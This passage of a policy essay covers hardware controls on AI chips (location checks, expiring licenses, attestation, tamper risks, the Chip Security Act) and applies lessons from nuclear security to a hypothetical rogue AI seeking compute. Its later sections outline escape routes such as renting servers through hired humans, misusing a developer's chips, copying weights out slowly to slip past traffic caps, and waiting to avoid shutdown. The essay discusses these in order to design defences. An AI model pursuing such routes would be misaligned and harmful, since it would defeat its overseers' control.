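The main weakness of location verification is that a chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers typically divert chips in transit, for example by importing them legally through a shell company in a third country and relabelling them. Nobody can locate a chip in a crate this way, but an authority with a registry could still notice that the chips had never reported from their declared site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly argues that the authorities would notice if a large number of chips already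 in use stopped reporting at once. Somebody would still have to investigate, because chips can fail to report for innocent reasons, such as a data center keeping its machines off the internet for security.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to return a few chips, chosen at random by serial number, to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline makes it difficult to fetch a chip from another country first. Suppose an owner has diverted 10% of a large shipment. If officials request 30 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

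1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

The shipment could contain 1,000 chips or 100,000, and the chance would be almost the same.

### Licenses that expire

Location checks can show that a chip has moved, but they don't stop it from working. A licensing mechanism would make the chip stop, or run very slowly, unless an authority kept renewing its permission.

In the design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes in most detail, the chip contains a licensing authority's public key and a counter. The chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a license that includes it, so the owner can't use the same license twice. Circuits on the chip check the signature and add the licensed allowance to the counter. Computation reduces the counter, and at zero the chip stops working properly. *Resourced Authority* (2026) notes that a license can include both a budget and an expiry date, and that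 the chip can check them without a network connection. The budget must be in a unit the hardware can count, such as operations or running time.

Earlier, 1,000 diverted H100s performed 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP over five years. With 30-day licenses they would perform at most

9.5 × 10^24 × 30 / 365 ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP

before the licenses ran out, about a sixtieth as much. One proposal, called offline licensing, would then cut each chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. The thousand chips would together do the work of ten. Intel has sold a similar feature commercially, which lets customers pay to unlock functions on processors they already own.

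Engineers disagree about where to put the control mechanism. One proposal spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another proposal, FlexHEG, passes all data to and from the AI chip through a separate processor in a sealed enclosure. One enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single flaw in it would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published a measurement of how much FlexHEG would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but Nvidia included those for debugging, so anyone who gained control of the firmware might be able to alter them.

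Nuclear exporters can also cut off a buyer after a sale, though more slowly, because reactors need fresh fuel every year or two. After India's 1974 test, the United States eventually stopped supplying fuel to the American-built Tarapur power station, but France took over in the early 1980s. The owner of a chip that required a license could not switch suppliers this way, because the chip would work only with a license signed by the right authority.

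### Attesting to workloads

A chip can count its operations, but the count does not show what they were for. Some researchers hope to learn more through a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the owner of the machine. Before the program starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it. A regulator can compare the signed hash with the hash of a program it has approved. In principle, a developer could show that it had run a particular safety test, or had kept its training below a limit, without revealing the model's weights.

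*Resourced Authority* describes the limit of signed records as "facts, not semantics". A record could show that a certain model used a certain amount of compute, but not whether the result was harmful.

The technology also has trouble with scale. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs that use several GPUs, though the company planned to add support for them.

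The other party must also trust the company that made the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the method is fast because it relies on this trust. That would matter in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because Chinese inspectors would have to rely on keys that an American company had installed. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, need no trusted hardware and reveal nothing private, but they are far too slow for a large training run.

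A third option is to have the developer save the model's weights at intervals and record a hash of each copy. Inspectors later pick some stretches of training, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that each rerun produces the next saved copy. This provides statistical evidence rather than proof, and nobody has yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient.

### Limits on which chips may connect

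A chip could also restrict its own connections, exchanging data at full speed only with a small, preauthorised group of chips and slowly with all others. One proposal, which goes back to a BIS request for comment, would allow less than one gigabyte a second outside the group.

During training, groups of chips have to combine the corrections to the model that each group computes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a full set of corrections would be as large as the model's 810-gigabyte file. A link carrying 1 gigabyte per second would take 13.5 minutes to transfer that set, while ordinary training repeats the exchange every few seconds.

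Newer training methods exchange data much less often. A startup trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines in several continents that synchronised once every 38 minutes. The 20 gigabytes of corrections would cross the restricted link in 20 seconds. Nobody knows yet whether such methods can keep up with the largest centralised runs. If they can, the limit will mainly inconvenience scientists whose simulations need fast connections.

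### Tampering by the holder

All these mechanisms have to work on a chip held by the party they restrict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* separates the likely attackers into commercial firms, well-funded criminal groups and states. Firms would mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware is a reasonable defence against that. Criminal groups could also physically tamper with the security circuits. The design with thousands of small blocks is vulnerable to this because each block has little room for protection. States have laboratories that can open and alter chips, but only one at a time.

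If a skilled team needed a day to unlock each chip, it would take almost twelve years to unlock the 4,300 H100s required for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days. Unlocking eight chips to run a stolen model would take the team eight days. A lock that attackers can defeat slowly therefore still protects well against large-scale training but poorly against small-scale use.

This arithmetic holds only if attackers have to work on each chip separately. A software flaw, or a weakness a spy introduced at the factory, could unlock a whole production run at once. Designers can make attacks riskier by having the chip erase its keys or blow internal fuses when someone opens it. Inspectors could then treat a damaged chip like a broken seal, as evidence that needs an explanation.

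### What exists and what needs new silicon

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates each mechanism by how close it is to use. "Near-term" means engineers have most of what they need. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it or put it into practice.

| Mechanism | Already on chips | Still missing | Rating |
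|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and firmware | Yes, on the H100 | Resistance to a state that holds the chip | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | Prototype on the H100 | Firmware or software update, landmarks | Near-term |
| Workload attestation | For bounded, single-GPU jobs | Support for whole clusters | Requires R&D |
| Secure counting of operations | Debugging counters only | New silicon for a secure version | Requires R&D |
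| Expiring licenses and off-switches | No | New silicon for a secure version | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connections | No | New silicon | Speculative |
| Approval by several governments | No | A design, and agreement on who signs | Speculative |

Experts don't agree on all of these ratings. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave hardware-enabled location tracking their lowest readiness grade, which they reserve for ideas without a functional prototype. The grade covered both tamper-resistant designs and simple delay measurements. It still seems fair for tamper-resistant designs, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's later software have made it out of date for delay measurements.

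The mechanisms closest to use can report on a chip, but those that could stop it from working still need years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it.

### The retrofit problem

Even a perfect mechanism would cover only the chips that have it. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, and that from today every new chip carries a lock. After t years, the share without one is

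1 / 2^t,

which is 50% after one year, 25% after two and about 6% after four.

The number of unlocked chips falls much more slowly than their share of the total. The stock is projected to be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Two years later the total would be 200 million, but the original 50 million would still have no lock. If 9% of those failed each year, about 41 million would remain. At the failure rates recorded on the Delta cluster, more than 49 million would remain. At 30% utilization, 41 million H100-equivalents could do enough computation in a year for tens of thousands of training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

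Delay makes the problem much worse because companies keep selling unlocked chips until the new ones are ready. The next table applies the development estimates above to the same starting stock and ignores failures.

| First locked chips ship | Chips without a lock | Time until they are 25% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 million | 2 years |
| In 18 months | 141 million | 3.5 years |
| In 4 years | 800 million | 6 years |

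The stock may not keep doubling for that long, which would make the last figure too high. But slower growth would also keep the unlocked chips a larger share of the total for longer.

Old chips drop out of the largest training runs within a few years but can run models for much longer. A regulator trying to slow the next generation of models could therefore accept a few years in which older chips lack these controls, but one worried about stolen weights could not.

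Firmware updates can shrink the gap left by older chips, because some of them already contain the necessary keys. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that nobody can add the mechanisms to a chip that lacks certain firmware, and that the gap lasts as long as the older chips remain useful. An update also requires the owner's cooperation, which a smuggler has no reason to give. A government might reach other owners by making updates a condition of repairs, new drivers or further purchases.

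### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress has mostly pursued location checks rather than locks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill is mainly meant to stop smuggling. In March 2026, days after the Supermicro arrests, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0.

Accounts of what the bill requires differ. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which would allow signal delay but not require it. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that some existing security practices would count. According to Eastland's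 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, by December the bill was set to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported chips. If a company could comply by keeping good inventories, the law might lead to few changes in the chips themselves.

The bill was close to passing but not yet law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In November the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

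Nvidia developed its own tracking software, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program on their servers that sends data on temperature, power use, faults and location to a service that Nvidia runs. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that the time chips took to communicate with Nvidia's servers could reveal which country they were in. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can only monitor, so Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden country but couldn't switch it off. Jacobs also thought it would do little against smuggling, because operators were free to decline it.

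In November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers. It first required new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol, and on 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will have to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

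The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Even if all were as fast as a B200, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or half a percent of the 50 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of the year. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the H100's generation, but it provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations. The H100s and H200s at the centre of much of the smuggling debate therefore have weaker protection.

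Still, the requirement could help with a case like Megaspeed's, because a neocloud whose imported chips were missing from the system would have to explain where they were. Eastland recalls that a trade group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now promotes a working version to its customers, which weakens that objection.

### Who holds the key

Nvidia's objection to off-switches is more serious than its objection to tracking. In August 2025 the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it denied that its chips contain any of the three and argued that they never should. Nvidia said a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found a way to use it could disable machines in hospitals, air-traffic control or research laboratories. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption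 device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each device's key. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and few people wanted a product that officials could open.

The Clipper Chip is only a partial precedent, since its keys would have let officials read private messages, while a licensing key would only switch chips on or off. Nvidia already holds a sensitive key, which it uses to sign firmware. Someone who stole it could sign harmful firmware but would still have to get it onto other people's machines. An expiring license is more dangerous because the chips stop by default. An attacker could shut them down without reaching any of them, by keeping the authority from issuing licenses until the current ones expired. Licenses that last for months would leave time for repairs but would also let stolen chips run for months.

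Governments could abuse the same power. A state that controlled the signatures could cut off a rival's hospitals and universities along with its weapons laboratories, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. It could also refuse licenses to domestic critics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that many states would reject such an arrangement however well the technology worked, and notes that the IAEA has no power to disable a member's nuclear facilities remotely.

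China raised the issue before anyone had built a kill switch. In the summer of 2025, just after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had back doors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning" functions, which American lawmakers were then proposing to require. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back door and published the denial in Chinese as well as English. A tracking law would make that denial harder to make and strengthen the case in Beijing for buying Chinese chips.

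One reply is to divide the power among several governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals under which a license would need signatures from all, or a majority, of a fixed group. If all five members of a group must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If only three of the five must sign, a shutdown takes three refusals, but three members can also license something the other two consider dangerous. No prototype of either arrangement exists.

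Another reply is to publish the design of the security circuits so that buyers can check them. The FlexHEG proposal recommends open-source components for this reason. Buyers would still have to confirm that the factory had built the published design, for example by cutting open a random sample of chips. A third reply is to use only location checks. These create no switch that someone could steal or abuse, but a missing chip would keep working.

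### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Uranium cannot carry a lock, but a finished nuclear weapon can have a permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States developed PALs because by 1960 it had stationed many nuclear weapons in allied countries, some of them mounted on allied aircraft with few American guards nearby, and members of Congress feared that someone might take one and use it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Later PALs disable the weapon after a few wrong codes.

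Like a licensed chip, a weapon with such a lock can be kept in another country while Washington decides whether it can be used. Both also trade some reliability for security. American commanders worried that codes might not reach them in a war, and the missiles on American submarines went without these locks for decades. A data center operator would likewise worry that a license might not arrive.

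In one respect, a license could protect a chip better than a permissive action link (PAL) protects a nuclear weapon. A thief who could not get past the PAL to arm a stolen weapon would still have several kilograms of plutonium, which a skilled group might use in a cruder bomb. A locked chip contains nothing comparable, since its only value to a thief is the computing that the lock prevents.

In most other respects, locking a nuclear weapon is easier. Soldiers also guard the weapons, which number in the thousands, so a lock only has to delay a thief until help arrives. Chip locks would have to hold on tens of millions of devices in private buildings, where some owners would have years to try to defeat them. The United States also owned the weapons it locked, so nobody had to accept a foreign-controlled lock on their own property.

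After 2001, American officials considered helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal with technology such as coded locks. The plan ran into legal problems and American reluctance to share weapon secrets, and Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that an American device might contain a hidden kill switch. Pakistan has since said that it uses its own coded locks. A country that imports AI chips cannot add its own locks, because the chip's maker has to build them in.

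## How nuclear material is kept from thieves and terrorists, and what carries over to a rogue AI

Uranium and plutonium cannot carry a coded lock, so governments have to prevent the theft itself with guards, fences, staff checks and accounting. Specialists call this work nuclear security, and it protects against criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees. The IAEA's safeguards cover the same material but are meant to catch a government that diverts its own uranium.

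The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers need not accept safeguards on their military stocks, which include most of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium. They still have to guard those stocks against thieves. The IAEA has no right to inspect how any country guards its nuclear material, though it issues recommendations and sends advisers to governments that invite them.

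A rogue AI has no territory and signs no declarations, so it resembles a thief more than a state. But much of nuclear security relies on thieves having to show up in person, carry something away and risk prison.

### Guards, staff checks and fewer sites

The surest way to protect a site from theft is to remove its weapons-usable material. Many research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium. Since 1978 the United States has helped their operators switch to fuel enriched to less than 20%, and American and Russian programs have taken back much of the old fuel. In the early 1990s, about 50 countries had at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. Three decades later, 22 did.

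Regulators define a "design basis threat" for sites that keep nuclear material, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number, their weapons and whether an employee would help them. Engineers then compare how long the attackers would need with how long the guards would take to respond. Suppose intruders need 12 minutes to get from the outer fence to the vault and out again, and the guards need 8 minutes to arrive in force. If an alarm goes off at the fence, the guards arrive with four minutes to spare. If nobody notices the intruders for the first five minutes, they leave a minute before the guards arrive. A wall therefore helps only if someone already knows the intruders are there.

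The cost of protecting nuclear material depends on the threat regulators assume. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006), a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, writes that simple, cheap upgrades will stop a few lightly armed outsiders or a single insider, but that stopping large, well-trained teams or a conspiracy among the staff is expensive and complicated.

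Employees are a particular risk because they know the alarms and can walk past the guards. Bunn notes that insiders helped in the documented thefts of nuclear material by outsiders. Operators check employees' backgrounds, require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the material, and give the ledger and the keys to different people. They also limit how many people have access, since a larger group is more likely to include a thief.

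Bunn expects little from radiation detectors at borders, the last line of defence. The material for a bomb fits in a briefcase and gives off weak radiation, and smugglers can choose a crossing without a detector. He prefers to protect material at its source because its owners know where it is. Once it has left the building, he writes, it becomes a thousand times harder to find.

### Treaties and the Nunn–Lugar program

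The main treaty on nuclear security is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. At first it dealt mostly with material in international transport. An amendment agreed in 2005 and in force since 2016 also obliges its parties to protect material in domestic use and storage, make sabotage a crime, and help each other recover stolen material. The amendment sets out principles, such as having several layers of defence, but doesn't set the number of guards a site needs, and nobody inspects the parties for compliance.

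The UN Security Council's 2004 decision on export controls, Resolution 1540, also binds states that never joined the convention. Every UN member must control its exports and borders, outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private actors to acquire nuclear weapons, and account for and guard related materials. States report to a committee that cannot punish them. Bunn wrote in 2006 that security levels varied widely because no binding global rules existed. Such rules exist now, but each government still decides how much protection is enough.

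The United States sometimes had to pay for security in other countries. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states had large stocks of bomb material, unpaid guards and broken fences. After one theft, according to Bunn, a Russian military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better". Under the Nunn–Lugar program, named after the two senators who proposed it in 1991, the United States paid for secure storage, alarms and the dismantling of missiles. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Russia ended most of the cooperation on its territory in 2014.

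### What states have reported

The IAEA keeps a database of nuclear and radioactive material that states have found outside their control. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Of these, 359 had a confirmed or probable link to trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 had unclear intent, and the other 3,147 probably had no such link. States added 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to late reports of older events. Only three of the 147 incidents added in 2024 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

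The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55% of them, about 400, happened during transport, and in more than 59% of those cases nobody has recovered the material. Most of the stolen items were radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which thieves often take for their resale or scrap value. Some of these sources can injure or kill people, but none can produce a nuclear explosion.

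Bomb material appears far less often. An IAEA fact sheet (2019) covering the years up to 2018 reports 12 trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. Most involved grams, but a few involved kilograms, and in some the seized material seemed to be a sample from a larger unsecured stock. Reporting is voluntary, and the IAEA doesn't know how many sales succeeded. According to Bunn, none of the known cases of stolen bomb material seem to have involved a real buyer, though he adds that thieves who had buyers may be the ones nobody caught.

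### Pelindaba and Y-12

Pelindaba, a research center near Pretoria, stores uranium from South Africa's former weapons program. The Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* puts the stock at nearly a quarter of a ton, enough for more than six bombs, each larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. One night in November 2007, four armed men cut the fence, slipped under the high-voltage wires and disabled some of the alarms and a communications cable. They walked three-quarters of a mile to the emergency center and climbed in using a ladder from a fire truck. At about the same time, a second group broke through another part of the fence.

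Security forces never confronted either group. The supervisor due to work that night used a wheelchair, but he had swapped shifts with a colleague, who brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog's barking alerted the couple to the intruders. The fiancé fought them and one of them shot him in the chest, but his fiancée phoned for help, and both groups fled.

The South African government called the raid a routine burglary. AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007) cited the operator as saying that a computer was missing, while the Center for Public Integrity says the raiders left with only a mobile phone. The head of the company that runs the site commissioned a private investigation, which concluded that the raiders had inside help and special training and were probably after the uranium. Nobody has published that report, and its contents are known only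 through people who described them to journalists. The raiders' skill with the alarms is good evidence of inside help but weaker evidence that they wanted the uranium. More than seven years after the raid, the police had charged no one.

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and it received the shipment from Kazakhstan. Its planned security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. In July that year three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at night and reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hit its wall with a hammer.

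The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards missed the activists who broke in. The alarms worked, but one officer checked with a movable camera and didn't notice the intruders on the screen, and another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering assumed it was maintenance. A fixed camera covering the stretch of fence where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. The first officer to arrive noticed them only when they came up to the car to surrender.

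The break-in showed that official ratings can be badly wrong. The plant's security had scored highly in assessments that drew on the contractors' reports on their own performance, and Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. The activists never entered the building, so the break-in did not test its inner defences.

### Bunn's model of the risk

As far as anyone has reported, no terrorist group has ever obtained enough material for a nuclear bomb. Bunn's model estimates how likely an attack is by splitting it into steps that must all succeed:

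attempts per year = number of capable groups × chance that each one tries in a year

chance that an attempt leads to an attack = chance of getting material × chance of building a working bomb × chance of delivering it.

In his example, two capable groups each have a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try to get the material in four ways.

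| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to a 20% chance of getting the material. Bunn assumes a 40% chance of building a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it, so an attempt leads to an attack with probability

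0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

With 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4% in a year, and

1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 29% in ten years.

Bunn calls these numbers one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. He counts three to six known attempts in the fifteen years before 2006, which would mean each group had a 10% to 20% chance of making an attempt each year, instead of 30%, and would lower the ten-year risk to between 11% and 21%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, found the calculation plausible but would have put the probability about ten times lower, because fissile material is so hard to get.

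The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting an attack. If better security halved the success rate of thefts by outsiders and insiders, made black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed, and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 14%. Counterterrorism that removed a fifth of the groups and cut the others' chance of success by 40% would lower it to about 15%. (Bunn's article gives 9.4% for that case, but the calculation mistakenly uses the yearly risk, 0.034, instead of the risk per attempt, 0.056.) On these assumptions, guarding the material and pursuing the groups reduce the risk by about the same amount.

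### The weakest site

Some earlier models assumed that every facility had the same fixed chance of theft, or that the risk grew with the quantity of material. Bunn instead assumes that a few groups make a few attempts and choose their targets. If 99 of 100 sites would each stop 99% of thieves and the last would stop only half, a thief who picks a site at random succeeds about 1.5% of the time, but one who knows which site is weakest succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling the guards at the 99 good sites doesn't change the second thief's chances, but bringing the weak site up to the same standard cuts them to 1%.

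The same reasoning explains why having fewer sites helps. If each site has a 2% chance of being badly protected, a country with 20 sites has a 33% chance of having at least one such site, and a country with 200 has a 98% chance. The quantity at each site matters much less. Bunn writes that a store with material for a thousand bombs poses little more risk than one with material for ten, because a thief needs only enough for one.

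This advice depends on knowing which site is weakest. Before July 2012, few officials would have named Y-12. Thieves may not know either, which gives weak sites some protection. Attackers can also adapt to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and nobody knows how much they could adapt.

### Good security or few attempts

The lack of nuclear terrorism is not strong evidence that nuclear security works, because that security may rarely have been tested. Bunn found no confirmed attack by outside terrorists on a nuclear site or transport that was clearly meant to steal weapons or material. He calls this a puzzle, since some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. He also thinks there may have been no capable group interested in a nuclear bomb until the late 1980s, in which case more than forty years without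 nuclear terrorism tell us little about how good the guards were.

Terrorists may not know which sites hold the right material, or they may expect an open raid to set off such an intense search that they wouldn't have time to build a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to buy material instead. Buyers and sellers in that market have good reason to distrust each other.

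The years since Bunn's article are a weak test of his estimate. At 3.4% a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 0.966^20, or about 50%. At a tenth of that rate, it is about 93%. The absence of an attack is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower rate, and is consistent with both.

Security has probably helped prevent thefts of nuclear material. Incidents involving the material have continued to decline, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and thieves can no longer steal highly enriched uranium from reactors that have given it up. But at Pelindaba the fence failed, and the intruders were thwarted by a swapped shift and a barking dog. The people who got past the fences at Y-12 were protesters. The record probably owes at least as much to the small number of serious attempts as to the quality of the guards. It therefore doesn't show that nuclear security,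 used as a model for AI, would withstand frequent attempts.

### A rogue AI in the thief's place

A rogue AI needs a place to run, and a single eight-chip server may be enough for a copied model. It could get one by any of the routes in Bunn's table. It could break into someone's computers from outside, misuse the computers of the developer that runs it, buy stolen access to a cloud account, or find a government or company willing to host it. It could also rent chips from one of the many companies that offer them, a route the table lacks because nobody lawfully sells highly enriched uranium to strangers.

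At the cloud price of $5.60 per H100 per hour that Sastry and colleagues cited in 2024, eight chips cost about $33,000 a month. An AI system that could earn or steal that much could rent them. If a provider checked identities, the system could hire a person to open the account, who might not know who the real customer was. In Bunn's account, buyers and sellers of uranium each have to fear that the other is a policeman or a swindler, whereas a cloud company welcomes new customers.

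The number of attempts may change most. Bunn's model allows each group at most one serious attempt a year, since planning a raid takes people and time. A software system can probe hundreds of sites in an afternoon. Suppose that each attempt were a hundred times less likely to succeed than in Bunn's example, or 0.056%, but that there were 600 attempts a year instead of 0.6. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

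1 − (1 − 0.00056)^600 ≈ 29%

in a single year, about as high as his estimate for nuclear terrorism in ten. The sum treats the attempts as independent, which they would not be. One software flaw might open many sites at once, and a wave of similar attempts would warn the defenders. If each attempt had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that 600 went unnoticed would be about 0.2%. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, as the officers at Y-12 did not.

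The probabilities Bunn assigns to building and delivering a bomb also don't carry over to a rogue AI. In his example, 72% of the groups that get the material still fail to carry out an attack. A rogue AI has no comparable step between getting chips and running on them, although it would still need time and computing power to do serious harm.

The table lists the main nuclear security measures, the equivalent of each for compute, and how well that equivalent would work against a rogue AI.

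| Nuclear measure | Counterpart for compute | Against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites with bomb material | Fewer places that hold model weights and large clusters | Still useful |
| Design basis threat | Defences tested against the model's own abilities | Still useful, with frequent revision |
| Staff checks and the two-person rule | Tests of the model, and independent approval of risky actions | Still useful, if the approver really is independent |
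| Fixing the weakest site | Better security and customer checks at the weakest provider | Still useful, but there are far more sites |
| Prosecution | Prosecution of people who help | Works only on the people |
| Guarded transport | Guarded chip shipments | Little use |
| Border and radiation detectors | Limits on data leaving a data center | Useless at a border |

### Measures that keep their force

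Keeping material at fewer sites carries over best to model weights, because a developer that stores its weights on a few well-protected systems has fewer copies to watch. Large clusters are also easier to protect when a few companies own them. But concentrating chips adds a risk, because an AI that takes over a larger cluster can run more copies of itself, whereas a uranium thief gains little from a larger store. A very large cluster therefore needs better protection than a small one.

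A design basis threat for a rogue AI would describe its skills instead of its weapons. Developers can test a model before relying on it, which nuclear guards can't do with a terrorist group. But the tests may miss abilities, and the description has to change with each new model. It also has to account for the number of copies of the AI, which would grow with every site it takes over.

Insider controls matter most, because a rogue AI may start out inside the facility. Developers that use AI systems to write code and manage computing jobs give those systems passwords and permissions, as they would an employee. The nuclear rules suggest that no single employee or AI system should be able to copy the weights, create accounts or start a large job alone. The person with the key to a nuclear vault should not also keep its ledger, which likewise suggests that an AI system should not keep the records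 of its own work.

The two-person rule works because two employees are unlikely to both be dishonest. If one employee in a thousand would steal, independently of the others, the chance that both members of a random pair would steal is about one in a million. Two copies of an AI model come from the same training, so if one would steal compute, the other probably would too. A person or a quite different system would therefore be a better second approver than another copy. The similarity does help with testing, because a problem found in one copy is probably present in all of them.

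Securing the weakest site is at least as important for compute as for uranium, because a rogue AI needs so little compute. It could use a small cloud company that doesn't check its customers, a forgotten account with a stolen password, or a university cluster that is idle half the time. A campaign to secure the worst nuclear sites can come close to finishing, as the fall to 22 countries with weapons-usable material shows, but chips sit in many thousands of places and new ones appear every month. Raising the minimum security standard would make a rogue AI's search longer and easier to detect, but wouldn't end it.

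Governments could adopt a resolution like 1540 that requires every state, including those that host few chips today, to have laws on securing data centers and checking their customers. Richer countries could also pay for better security elsewhere, as under Nunn–Lugar, since a rogue AI running in one country can act in all of them. A study by Ding, which Hatz reviews, found that the United States could share simple nuclear safety and security technology with Russia and China more easily than complex systems, which required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. Advice on passwords and customer checks should therefore be easier to share than help with protecting a rival's most advanced models.

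### Measures that lose their force

The threat of prison deters thieves but cannot deter an AI, although the prospect of being discovered and shut down might lead an AI to wait for a better chance. Prosecution can still deter people who might help an AI. Bunn suggests that police pose as buyers and sellers of nuclear material and offer rewards for tips, so that real buyers and sellers become more afraid of each other. The same methods could make people wary of renting servers for a stranger online, but they would not stop an AI that needed no human help.

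Guarding chip shipments would also make little difference, because a rogue AI cannot run on chips in transit and would prefer ones that are already installed, powered and connected.

Little of border control carries over to AI, because weights can cross a border as ordinary data, and a rogue AI that rents a server abroad may not need to bring any hardware. The nearest equivalent to a radiation detector is a limit on how much data can leave the building where the weights are stored. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, copying Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days instead of under two hours, which would give staff time to notice. An AI could still avoid notice by sending the weights slowly, in small pieces among ordinary traffic, much as someone might take plutonium from a plant a few grams at a time. The cap also would not stop an AI that stayed where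 it was and misused the developer's own chips.

Bunn's reason for guarding material at the source also applies to weights, because the developer knows where they are until the first copy escapes. Once stolen, uranium can lie hidden in a cellar for years without drawing attention, but a rogue AI has to keep using chips, electricity and a network connection, and the owner of any of these could cut off its access.

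## Cutting off a rogue AI's compute

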